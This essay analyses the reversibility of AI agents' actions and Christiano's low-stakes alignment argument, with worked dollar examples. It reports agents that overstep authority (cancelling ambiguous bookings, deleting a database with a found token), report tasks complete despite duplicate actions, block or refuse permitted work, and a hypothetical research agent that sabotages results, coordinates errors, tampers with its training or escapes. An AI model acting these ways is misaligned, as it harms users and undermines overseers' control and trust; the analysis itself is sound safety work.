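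A firm that wants to use such labels should write down the assumptions beside each one. "Restorable by the assistant for 30 days, if nobody outside the firm has seen the change" is much more useful than "R1" because an employee can check whether it is true.

### What agents do when a tool offers an undo

Making an action reversible can change how an agent behaves as well as how much harm its mistakes do. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search results showed one matching reservation but gave a total of two. An agent that cancelled the one shown might have cancelled the wrong Sophia Silva's flight.

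This happened in 54% of runs across 36 agents, most of them built on older or smaller models, and in 20% of runs when the search showed both reservations. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second reservation every time and never cancelled either without asking. The tool's description stated in all these runs that the action was permanent.

Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on such a request if it has seen enough to know that only one record fits, if the user has settled the question, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The last option is attractive because it avoids interrupting the user. The agent can cancel the likelier reservation, report that there was another, and restore the cancelled one if it guessed wrong.

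To test this, they repeated some of the tasks with 13 of the earlier agents. This time they told the agents in the description that the user could undo the action at any time, and gave them a tool to undo it. Several agents that had held back became more willing to act. When the request named a clear record first and an ambiguous one second, the rate at which four agents acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points.

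Twelve agents acted when the search reported a second match, and 11 of them told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. So although the undo tool was available, the user would often have had no reason to use it.

In the earlier example of the flight change, acting without asking was worth 7 − 6*u*, where *u* is the fraction of mistakes that go unnoticed, and asking first was worth 6. If the customer relies on the assistant to point out its doubts, and it does so half the time, *u* is 0.5 and acting is worth only 4. The assistant should then ask, even though undoing the change would cost nothing. An undo tool that makes agents act more often without making them report more often could leave users worse off.

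The experiment didn't include the newest models, and its rule for identifying disclosure, which searched for words such as "another", may have missed some cases. The experiment also didn't test what users would do with the information. One agent, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it had acted on a single displayed match, but this was in the version where the cancellation was permanent, so by then the user could only try to book again.

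Zhao and colleagues instructed agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if more than one record matched the request. This reduced how often agents acted on ambiguous requests from 54% to 9%, but 16 of the 36 agents then rarely acted even when the request was clear. Only seven used the instruction selectively, holding back on ambiguous requests while still acting on clear ones.

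### Mistakes that agents don't report

Even a careful agent has no doubt to report when nothing suggests it has made a mistake. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, whose search tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose it was. Two of the newest models changed it in about a fifth. These two models look at a second record whenever something indicates that one exists, but nothing in this experiment indicated that.

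A change to the wrong customer's account might be easy to reverse, but nobody can reverse it until somebody notices it, which may be when the other customer receives an unexpected email. A better search tool helped more than caution did. When the tool required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, the agents changed no wrong accounts and completed about as many tasks as they did when there was only one customer. This check depends on the customer knowing the address and telling the truth.

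Agents also fail to report actions that they have accidentally repeated. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examines what happens when a request fails and the agent can't tell whether it took effect. The agents were no more careful about repeating irreversible actions, such as sending emails or posting comments, than about repeating other changes. In one set of tests, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate action. In 90% of these runs the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so someone reading its report would have seen no reason to check.

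Current models also produce duplicates. GPT-6 Sol did so in 20% of the runs with a fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23%. Better judgement could prevent only some of these duplicates, since even a hypothetical agent that always knew what had happened to each request would have produced them in 12% of runs. To prevent the rest, the services that receive the requests would have to change, for example by recognising repeated reference numbers.

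### Refusing actions that have no way back

If agents don't adjust their behaviour to how reversible an action is, software such as POLAR can block calls that it finds no good way to undo. In customer-service tests by Kang and colleagues, POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry: four in airline, three in telecom and one in retail.

Most of the models were small, and the gains were concentrated among the weaker ones. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so preventing it from changing anything may improve its score. The researchers came close to testing this by restricting POLAR to exact undo steps. Its airline rules contained none, so it refused nearly every change. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in a separate run. The difference is too small to favour either version, so the experiment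 provides no evidence that working out an undo sequence is better than refusing the change.

The retail scores seem to have fallen because POLAR blocked actions that the shop can't easily undo but that customers are entitled to. The retail calls it blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 attempted returns and 103 exchanges.

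Kang and colleagues did not record which blocked calls would have done harm. They also designed a version that asks the customer for confirmation instead of refusing, but their records were too incomplete to compare its results. Asking seems more promising for returns, since the customer can usually confirm in one word, and a return the customer has confirmed is not a mistake.

### What developers ask of their models

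Developers also try to teach models to be careful. In the current version of its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. The company asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. On long tasks where waiting would cause a long delay, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for a way to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible.

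The word "clear" matters as much as "reversible" there, because the agents in the undo experiment seldom mentioned their doubts. Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, models should likewise limit side effects, prefer ones that are easy to reverse, and tell the user about them. Both documents leave the model to judge what is reversible, a question on which the registry and its reviewer often differed.

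Tests suggest that newer models are more careful, though not reliably so. In the system card published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office environments, the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. In a separate test described in its announcement of the model, OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed what they were authorised to do. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

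These improvements are large, but they show how well agents stay within their authority more than how reversible their actions are. An agent can exceed its authority by reading a file, which changes nothing, and it can permanently delete the wrong database while doing an authorised job. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did damage and also exceeded its authority by using an access token it had merely found.

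Anthropic tests destructive behaviour more directly. The table of contents of one of its system cards lists two evaluations of "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals". One uses an artificial set of computer systems, and the other starts from recorded Claude Code sessions and presumably lets a model continue from a chosen point. The second is closer to ordinary work, where a deletion is usually a shortcut to something the user did ask for.

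In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. If so, some destructive actions don't come from misjudging what the user would allow, and labelling a tool "irreversible" more clearly would not prevent them. A firm can still withhold the tool, or keep a backup that the agent has no permission to delete.

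## The low-stakes argument and where reversibility enters it

An agent that sometimes takes destructive actions may still be safe to use if no single action does much harm and if training on its mistakes soon stops them. Paul Christiano set out this argument in 2021 while looking for a part of the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to do what people want) that researchers could work on separately. He did not claim that real AI systems meet the argument's conditions. Anyone who treats today's agents as low-stakes has to make that claim separately, usually on the grounds that the agents' mistakes are reversible.

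### The argument step by step

1. People care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model.
2. The developer keeps training the model on the decisions it actually faces.
3. When circumstances change, the model may behave badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it.
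4. Because a small number of decisions matters little, the total loss during these bad periods is small.
5. The main remaining task is to find a good training objective, meaning a way of scoring decisions that gives high scores to the ones people would want.

Suppose an airline changes its cancellation rules, and the travel assistant keeps applying the old ones. Given the first two premises, the developer can wait until the mistakes appear and train on those, instead of having to foresee this change and every other one before releasing the model.

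The second premise is harder to satisfy than it may seem. The travel firm rents its model, so only the developer can retrain it, and if the developer isn't allowed to read its customers' records, it can't easily train on the mistakes in them. The fifth step is also a large task. If the developer scores the assistant by customers' ratings, and customers rate false messages highly because they are reassuring, retraining will produce more of them.

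### The formal version

Christiano also stated the low-stakes condition mathematically. An AI receives a sequence of *T* inputs and gives an output for each. The definition uses three other quantities.

- ***U*[*t*](*y*)** is the expected utility if the AI gives the output *y* at step *t* and makes aligned decisions at every later step. Utility measures how good the outcome is, and dollars will do for the examples here.
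- **ρ** (rho) is an upper limit on the difference *U*[*t*](*y*) − *U*[*t*](*y′*) between any two outputs at the same step. It limits how much one decision can matter.
- ***k*** is the retraining latency, counted in decisions. The developer can train the model on everything up to decision *t* before the model has to make decision *t* + *k*.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned model would achieve. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of". Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks the longer people use the AI. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only when ρ*k*, the total damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

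The proof sketch first divides the total loss among individual decisions. Suppose a trip is worth $1,000 to a customer if the assistant makes no mistakes, and the assistant makes three decisions.

| What the assistant does | Value if every decision from here on were aligned, before this one | The same value afterwards | Loss from this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the seat by mistake | $1,000 | $950, since rebooking costs $50 extra | $50 |
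| Tells the worried customer that all is well | $950 | $920, since the fare has risen by $30 | $30 |
| Rebooks the seat | $920 | $920 | $0 |

The three losses add up to $80, which is exactly the gap between the $1,000 that aligned decisions would have achieved and the $920 that the customer got. This works for any sequence, because the value left after one decision is the value available before the next. In symbols, if *y*\*[*t*] is the aligned output at step *t* and *y*[*t*] the actual one, then *U*[*t*+1](*y*\*[*t*+1]) = *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*]). All the values in between cancel, so that

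total shortfall = sum over all *t* of (*U*[*t*](*y*\*[*t*]) − *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*])).

The argument reduces a question about the long-term effects of many connected decisions to a sum of separate scores, one for each decision. If the training objective could supply these scores exactly, the developer could train the model to improve them. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute them, since some decisions depend on facts that won't be known for years. He settles for a model that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can know.

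### What the definition counts as lost

Reversibility enters the formal definition through the assumption that every later decision is aligned, although the word "reversible" does not appear there. The first mistake in the table took away a seat on a trip worth $1,000, but the loss is only $50 because a good successor would have rebooked at once. So ρ already excludes whatever a good successor would repair.

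ρ therefore limits the residual loss in a broad sense, which includes the cost of the repair and any harm that occurs before a successor could act. Loss from delay beyond that point counts against later decisions. The fare rose by $30 because the assistant reassured the customer when it should have rebooked, so the $30 counts against that second decision, not the cancellation.

Whether the earlier state is restored does not in itself affect ρ. The email with a hotel's address is irreversible but harmless, so it adds nothing to ρ. If the assistant deletes a database and staff restore it perfectly in a day, ρ must include the day's wages and the lost sales. The successor may also compensate someone, or leave a small mistake alone because it isn't worth fixing. When a stranger has read a traveller's medical notes, any successor can do little, and nearly all the harm remains.

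The successor is an aligned model of about the same ability, so it can't repair damage it has no way of noticing. If the assistant changes the wrong customer's account and nothing in its records shows the mistake, the loss stays in ρ until somebody complains. But the successor doesn't need to carry out every repair itself. If it lacks permission to restore a backup, it can still tell an administrator that the database is gone.

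Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert, use almost the same quantity as ρ. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the recoverability parameter μ as the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes every action afterwards. The main difference is that μ compares an action with the expert's choice, while ρ compares any two outputs. Informally, a small μ means that it is possible to recover from a bad action, whether or not the program returns to its earlier state.

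Under this condition, according to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the total loss is at most μ × the number of steps × the error rate. The error rate has to be measured in the situations that the program itself gets into. A rate measured while the expert is in charge could be much too low, because an expert rarely gets into the trouble that mistakes lead to.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows how much a program's loss depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. In the paper's examples, the program loses 1 for each step it spends outside one particular state. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the program errs in 0.1% of them. If recovery takes five steps, a program that learns from an expert's corrections loses at most about 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5. If recovery is impossible, an early mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. The loss can then grow with the square of the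 task's length, to about 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000, whichever learning method the researchers use.

Training on a program's own decisions isn't always necessary, though. Foster and colleagues proved that learning from recordings alone can do about as well if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the program can represent the expert's behaviour. Their proof assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't cover an airline changing its cancellation policy, which is the kind of case Christiano's second premise is meant to address.

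### Regret and convex losses

Christiano gets from the sum of separate losses to the bound by borrowing from the theory of online learning, in which a program makes a prediction, receives feedback and adjusts before the next one. Regret is the program's total loss minus the total loss of some comparator, often the single model that would have done best over the whole sequence. If an assistant's mistakes cost $900 in a month, and those of the best fixed model would have cost $300, its regret is $600. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in his foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) that this measure needs no assumption about where the data come from. An adversary could even choose the data, so regret suits an argument about changing circumstances.

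The usual training method for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent. After each batch of examples, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that reduces the loss. If the loss is convex, the method's regret grows no faster than √*T*.

A loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, if mixing two sets of parameters never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. The slope of a convex loss at any point limits how much better any other point could be, and the proof of the bound relies on this limit. The loss of a neural network has many separate valleys, and the slope in one doesn't limit how much deeper another could be. The bound is therefore unproven for the models that agents run on.

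Christiano acknowledged this and gave a heuristic argument instead. Failing to find the best parameters in training limits an unaligned model as much as an aligned one, so it is fair to compare with the best model that training can find. A good alignment method also has to come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of what the bound requires. The aligned model in his comparison changes over time, whereas the standard theorems compare with a fixed one, but he expected similar methods to handle this.

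One reader objected that the best model that training can find may be the wrong standard. Without the AI, a firm would employ people or use some other system, and these might do better than any model of that type. The objection seems right for a firm deciding whether to use an agent at all, because a small regret shows only that the agent is nearly as good as the best model that training can find.

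Newer evidence partly supports the heuristic. In convex problems of this kind, the excess loss after *t* steps of training falls in proportion to 1/√*t* in the worst case, which adds up to a total proportional to √*T* over *T* steps. Ordinary training runs of language models don't follow that curve, but *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that runs using a different method, called schedule-free learning, follow it so closely after an initial period that early losses predict later ones almost exactly. The loss in those runs measures how well models predict text, and an agent whose customers and suppliers keep changing is a harder case. The curve also approaches the best loss for that model, and a model that reaches it need not be aligned.

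### The bound in dollars

Suppose a large booking service's assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day and the developer needs 30 days to retrain it. Then *k* is 300,000. If no decision can cost more than $50 after a good successor has done its best, ρ*k* is $15 million, which is the loss if every decision goes as badly as possible. If the assistant errs in 0.1% of its decisions, it makes about 300 mistakes, and the expected loss is at most $15,000.

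The $15,000 is an average, and the loss in a single period can be much larger. If mistakes were independent, there would be close to 300 in every 30-day period. But suppose the assistant works perfectly until a change in an airline's website makes it wrong about everything, and that this happens in one period out of a thousand. The average loss is the same, but the service could lose the full $15 million in that one period. The low-stakes condition requires ρ*k* to be affordable because a model's past error rate may not hold when circumstances change.

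Suppose the assistant can also make one kind of decision that can cost $10 million, such as a transfer from the company's main account. If it can do so at any step, ρ is $10 million and ρ*k* is $3 trillion. The company doesn't have $3 trillion to lose, so the bound is uninformative. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the limit on the expected loss is $3 billion.

The service can lower the worst case by restricting when the transfer tool is available. If the software offers the tool for only three decisions in the 30 days, and every other decision can cost at most $50, the service can add up the two kinds separately. The worst case is then 3 × $10 million plus about $15 million, or about $45 million. Requiring a person's approval for those three transfers would bring it back towards $15 million, if the person checks them properly. The assistant rarely makes large transfers, but this doesn't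 lower the worst case, because ρ covers every output available to it and its habits may change during the period the bound covers.

The factor √*T* causes another problem. The assistant makes 3.65 million decisions in a year. If the unstated multiple is 1, ρ*k*√*T* is about $29 billion, far more than the $182.5 million that would be lost if every decision that year cost the full $50. The formula gives a figure below this worst case only once *T* is greater than *k*², or 90 billion decisions, which would take the assistant almost 25,000 years.

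*Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better bound on regret, roughly √(*T* + *D*) for convex losses, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. If every decision waits *k* steps for its feedback, *D* is about *kT*, and the limit in dollars becomes roughly ρ√(*kT*).

| Period | Decisions | Every decision costs $50 | ρ*k*√*T* | ρ√(*kT*) |
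|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.65 million | $182.5 million | $29 billion | $52 million |
| 10 years | 36.5 million | $1.8 billion | $91 billion | $165 million |

In the last column, the average loss per decision falls from about $14 over one year to about $4.50 over ten. Both are far above the 5 cents that an error rate of 0.1% implies, as expected, because the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of events.

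Retraining every day instead of every 30 days would cut ρ*k* to $500,000 and the one-year limit in the last column to about $10 million, but it can't remove the regret completely. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) shows that regret splits into a part that comes from learning, which exists even without delay, and a part that the delay adds.

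The service can also switch the assistant off long before the developer has retrained it. If it does so after one day, it can have lost at most $500,000. But as with the reversal delay, this limit depends on how quickly someone notices the problem and acts, and Knight Capital's staff were too slow.

### An imperfect objective

The calculation so far assumes a perfect training objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's argument without this assumption. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

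The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed time such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre. They train the agent with rewards from debates, in which one AI system looks for flaws in another's answers, and they keep training it while it is in use.

Even after successful training, the agent will make mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, because the judges of the debates have blind spots. Buhl and colleagues add a term for this, and the bound becomes O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). The new term grows in proportion to *T*. If a flawed objective leaves the booking service's assistant wrong in 0.1% of its decisions, the mistakes cost up to $182,500 every year, and further training on the same objective will not reduce that cost.

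These remaining mistakes may not be random. An agent that wanted to sabotage the research would concentrate on actions the judges can't recognise as bad, so the safety case treats every mistake as the worst possible. It then has to show that sabotage requires some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and *Z* is 50. The agent makes ten errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in a run is negligible. But if the agent can concentrate its errors in a few runs, up to one run in five could reach 50 without raising the average above ten. A low-stakes argument that relies on an average error rate is therefore much weaker against an agent that coordinates its mistakes.

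Resetting the datacentre keeps errors in one run from building on errors in another, unless the agent interferes with the reset. But if developers have already read and believed a false paper, the reset doesn't undo that. The developers therefore put each paper through several more debates before anyone uses it.

*Z* may also fall over time, because continued training can make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to do the same damage. In Christiano's terms, ρ could rise while the developers still rely on an old estimate. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument was not strong with 2025 techniques, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes.

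### Intact training and human control

Christiano's informal description of low stakes includes a condition missing from the formulas. AI systems must be unable to interfere quickly with their own training or to take resources out of human control. When one attempts this, people still have time to gather new data, retrain it and change its behaviour "before anything irreversibly bad happens". The condition covers all the world's AI systems together, so a firm can't establish it by examining its own agent.

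The formal definition captures part of this condition. Suppose an agent copies itself to computers that its developer can't reach. An aligned successor could not recall the copy, so *U* falls sharply and ρ has to be very large. Suppose instead that the booking assistant interferes with its own training by switching off the recording of its decisions. An aligned successor would report this and turn the recording back on, so the difference in *U* is close to zero and ρ stays small.

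But the next decision comes from the same model that switched the recording off. Retraining may then never happen, so *k*, which was 300,000, now has no limit. The definition treats *k* as a constant, so someone has to make sure separately that the agent can't change it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, commented on Christiano's post that he thought the low-stakes setting mostly assumes away the problems caused by an AI being part of the world it acts on, such as direct changes to its reward or a takeover of its training. Christiano replied that low stakes are a plausible factual assumption. In such a setting, the reward really is protected from tampering, so researchers can ignore many of those problems without pretending that no AI could ever tamper with it.

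Christiano worried that researchers could misuse the assumption if the training method itself determined whether decisions were low-stakes. He answered that the stakes are part of the problem people face in the world, and that a training method that introduces high stakes has failed. He conceded that this isn't entirely fair, because *U* depends on the training procedure, so "you could still be cheating". Shah agreed that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit in this way than an assumption about the AI, such as the assumption that it tries to do what its objective rewards.

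Another reader asked whether assuming fixed low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Continuous retraining could be one such method. It requires the developer to pass records from the live agent to the system that trains it, and an agent that can alter those records can influence its own training. An agent that is trained once and then left unchanged can't do this, but it also doesn't learn from its mistakes.

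Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may need evidence that the agent will not disable its online training, and suggest regular outside checks that the company follows the agreed procedure. The booking service can also take simpler precautions by sending the assistant's records straight to storage that the assistant cannot edit, and by giving the assistant no access to the training system or the accounts that control it. The assistant then has far fewer ways to lengthen *k*.

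## Which sense of reversibility the low-stakes argument needs

Even with its training intact, an agent is low-stakes only if the losses it can cause before retraining are tolerable. People usually infer that they are from the reversibility of the agent's actions, and whether this inference is valid depends on which of the three senses of reversibility they mean. A sense is sufficient if an agent whose every action is reversible in that sense must be low-stakes, and necessary if no agent can be low-stakes without reversibility in that sense.

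### Testing the three senses

Reversibility in principle is neither sufficient nor necessary for low stakes. PocketOS apparently got all its data back, but by then rental customers had already arrived at counters that had no record of their bookings. Conversely, if the travel assistant buys a $5 city map that turns out to be out of date, and the shop gives no refunds, the loss is permanent but hardly matters.

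Reversibility at acceptable cost also fails both tests. Suppose the assistant leaves a nut allergy out of the meal request it sends to an airline. Adding the allergy takes ten seconds, but if nobody notices the omission before the flight, the traveller may eat the wrong meal. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm before they do so.

An acceptable cost can also be a very large sum. By the earlier rule, a reversal cost is acceptable if it is below the cost of waiting divided by the probability that the action is wrong. If missing a deadline would cost a firm $100,000 and its agent is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is $1 million, enough to bankrupt a firm with $500,000 in the bank. Conversely, a $50 rebooking fee is unacceptable if the assistant could have asked a customer sitting next to the screen, even though most firms can easily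 afford it.

If someone reverses an action before it does harm, nothing is lost, as long as any loss from reversing it counts as harm too. This sense is therefore sufficient for a single action. But a firm can't tell in advance whether anyone will reverse an action in time. The standard is also stronger than necessary, and an agent held to it could hardly send an email. If the assistant gives a traveller the wrong street number for a restaurant, nobody might correct it in time, but the traveller only has to walk for another ten minutes.

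### A limit on the loss that remains

The low-stakes argument can use a weaker premise, which concerns the size of losses and doesn't require anyone to restore an earlier state:

1. For every action available to the agent, the loss that remains after people have responded as well as they realistically can is small.
2. The combined loss from everything the agent can do before retraining changes its behaviour is affordable.
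3. Throughout that time, people can still notice what the agent has done and correct both its effects and the agent itself.

The remaining loss includes harm done before people respond, the resources their response uses, and whatever they can't repair. The limits on single and combined losses correspond to ρ and ρ*k* in Christiano's bound, except that here harm from a slow repair is counted as part of the loss from the original mistake.

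Limiting each action is not enough by itself, because the large booking service could still lose $15 million. A limit on the total loss holds only if retraining actually happens.

The premise covers every available action because a system can behave well on average and still, on rare occasions, do something disastrous. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano describes a system that seems to work well but decides, once in a quadrillion decisions, to start killing people. Tests of its average behaviour would almost certainly miss this. He prefers to define low stakes as a fact about the setting in which people use the AI, where "it's impossible to mess things up super fast".

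Buhl and colleagues argue in much this way that their research agent is safe. The agent can affect the outside world only by sending out papers, hiding harmful code in what it sends, or escaping from the datacentre. Resetting the datacentre helps, but their claim that the setting is low-stakes depends mainly on how little damage the agent could do in a few steps.

### Two clocks

Undoing an action and changing the model that took it are separate processes with separate delays. The reversal delay affects how much harm each mistake does, and the retraining latency affects how many mistakes the model makes.

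Suppose the travel assistant misreads flight numbers and sends two false cancellation notices a day.

| Staff correct each notice after | Average loss per notice | Developer retrains the model after | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $20 | 30 days | 2 × 30 × $20 = $1,200 |
| 3 hours | $400 | 30 days | 2 × 30 × $400 = $24,000 |
| 3 hours | $400 | 1 day | 2 × 1 × $400 = $800 |

Here the firm can compensate for slow corrections by retraining the model quickly, but this doesn't always work. A developer who retrains it overnight can't recall a customer list that the assistant sent out the day before.

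Wang and Qi (2026) measured both kinds of recovery in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*. In their experiments with simulated airline customers, a program read the records of an agent's failures and rewrote the agent's instructions. When they restored a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent's results returned to what they had been, apart from the usual variation between runs. When they had a model try to undo the rewrite without a saved copy, the share of tasks with the original result was 16 percentage points lower than that variation would explain.

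While the new instructions were in use, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond the usual variation, some for the better and some for the worse. Restoring the old instructions completely reverses the change to the agent, but it does not undo the effects on the customers in those tasks.

Retraining can also go wrong and need undoing. Wang and Qi propose that an automatic change to an agent should go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and someone has measured how reliable the automatic check is. They tested this on changes to instructions, not on retrained models.

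### The travel firm's five mistakes

Suppose the travel firm has 200 customers with upcoming trips, can afford to lose $20,000, and would have to wait 30 days for a retrained model. The argument's premise applies to every action the assistant's permissions allow, so the table lists the worst the assistant could do as well as what it did.

| The assistant's action | Remaining loss this time | Worst that the same permission allows in 30 days | Does it meet the premise? |
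|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits the shared document | None | A price $30 too low on 100 sales: $3,000 | Yes |
| 2. Cancels a booking | $300 for the higher fare | It cancels all 200 bookings: $60,000 | Only with a limit on cancellations |
| 3. Deletes the database | $1,000 in staff time and lost sales | It deletes the backup too, and the firm closes | Only if the assistant can't reach the backup |
| 4. Sends out the customer list | A stranger knows about one traveller's dialysis | It publishes everyone's medical notes, which no payment can undo | Only if the list contains nothing sensitive |
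| 5. Sends the false flight notice | $400 for an unneeded ticket | It sends the notice to all 200 customers: $80,000 | Only if a person checks after a few notices |

Only the edit currently meets the premise. The false notice was reversible at acceptable cost, but the permission to send notices does not meet the premise because one mistake can reach every customer at once. The cancelled booking was not reversible at acceptable cost, but a limit of two cancellations a day would keep the worst case to $18,000 over 30 days, at $300 per cancellation.

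The firm also has to be able to afford the combined losses from all the permissions. The edits and the limited cancellations could together cost $21,000, more than the firm can lose. Suppose the firm instead allows one cancellation a day, keeps the backup out of reach, removes sensitive details from the list and has a person check after every ten notices. If staff stop the notices and withdraw the permission to delete as soon as something goes wrong, the worst case is a loss of $3,000 + $9,000 + $1,000 + $4,000 = $17,000.

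### Disclosures and false beliefs that matter little

Nobody can take back a disclosure, but the premise allows disclosures that have no serious consequences. If the assistant tells a hotel when a guest will arrive, it doesn't matter that the hotel will always know. If it wrongly tells a traveller that a museum closes on Mondays, the traveller only misses a visit. The assistant could send many messages like these without putting the firm or its customers at much risk.

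In other circumstances, the same kind of message can do enormous damage. Suppose a customer is hiding from a violent former partner, who writes to the firm pretending to be a relative. If the assistant replies with the name of the hotel, which would be harmless in almost any other email, the former partner could find and kill the customer. A single false statement can be just as serious. If the assistant told a newspaper that an airline was about to close, thousands of people might cancel their flights, and the airline might fail as a result.

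Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, propose that reversibility should mainly determine how confident an agent must be before it acts. Taken strictly, this would require an agent to be as confident before telling a hotel an arrival time as before publishing medical notes. The size of the remaining loss is a better guide, since it accounts for reversibility without treating every irreversible action as equally dangerous.

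*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) comes closer to this by recommending describing an undo by its consequences as well as the command that performs it. For example, restoring an old version of a file does not take back software that a company has already released.

An agent that can only talk may also fail to satisfy the premise. Buhl and colleagues include a second copy of their system that answers researchers' questions but can't run code. They say this copy needs a separate safety argument, because it could give misleading advice or persuade the researchers to grant it more access.

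### Small harms that add up

Some losses appear only when several actions combine. Suppose a stranger wants to identify the customer behind an anonymous complaint. The stranger asks the assistant for four facts about the customer, such as their age group or destination, each on a separate occasion. Each fact fits one person in ten, so if there were 10,000 possible people at the start, the first answer leaves 1,000 and the fourth leaves one. Someone who judged each answer separately might call all four harmless.

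The premise covers this case because it limits the combined loss. Christiano's definition covers it too, since it measures the loss from each decision given everything that has already happened. The fourth answer would cause almost no loss by itself, but it causes a large loss after the other three. A developer who estimates ρ by judging each action in isolation will therefore get a figure that is too low.

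Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible calls may be too low for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks might miss errors that are harmful only in combination.

A firm can reduce the danger by limiting the total amount the assistant may disclose about each customer. False beliefs are harder to count. If the assistant describes every hotel a little too favourably, no single traveller loses much, but eventually customers may stop believing anything the firm tells them.

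### Copies that fail together

Many firms may use the same model, and its copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this with simulated markets in which agents forecast the answers to questions. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. For copies of the same model, *r* was 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. For agents built on different models, *r* was 0.40 and ten were worth about 2.2.

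Buying models from several developers therefore helps only partly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Both results concern forecasts, and the errors agents make with tools may be less correlated.

Suppose 500 travel firms use the same assistant, and an airline changes the layout of its website. On the same morning, each firm's assistant sends ten false cancellation notices. Every firm can afford its own $4,000 cost, but the total is $2 million. The 5,000 travellers also phone the airline at the same time, so each correction takes longer and costs more than if only one firm had made the mistake.

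The reply is to apply the premise to all the copies together. A firm can check its own share of the losses, but only the developer or a regulator is likely to see the total. The developer can release a new version to a few customers first, so that a shared mistake appears there before it spreads. Shared mistakes do have one advantage, because a single report can reveal a fault in every copy and a single retraining can fix it.

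Checks can share the same faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes a program, defends it and tests it, it tends to miss the same flaws it tends to create. Ordinary software that compares a flight number with the airline's records is a more independent check than a second copy of the assistant.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

If no one notices a mistake, no one will reverse it or retrain the agent to avoid repeating it. Unless a firm has evidence that someone will notice a mistake in time, it should therefore assume that the full loss will remain.

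Random checks are much better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. If staff check 5% of the assistant's messages and it makes 20 similar mistakes in a month, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it makes only one, the chance is 5%. Random checks therefore suit messages that can each cost a few dollars, but staff should check every message that could endanger someone.

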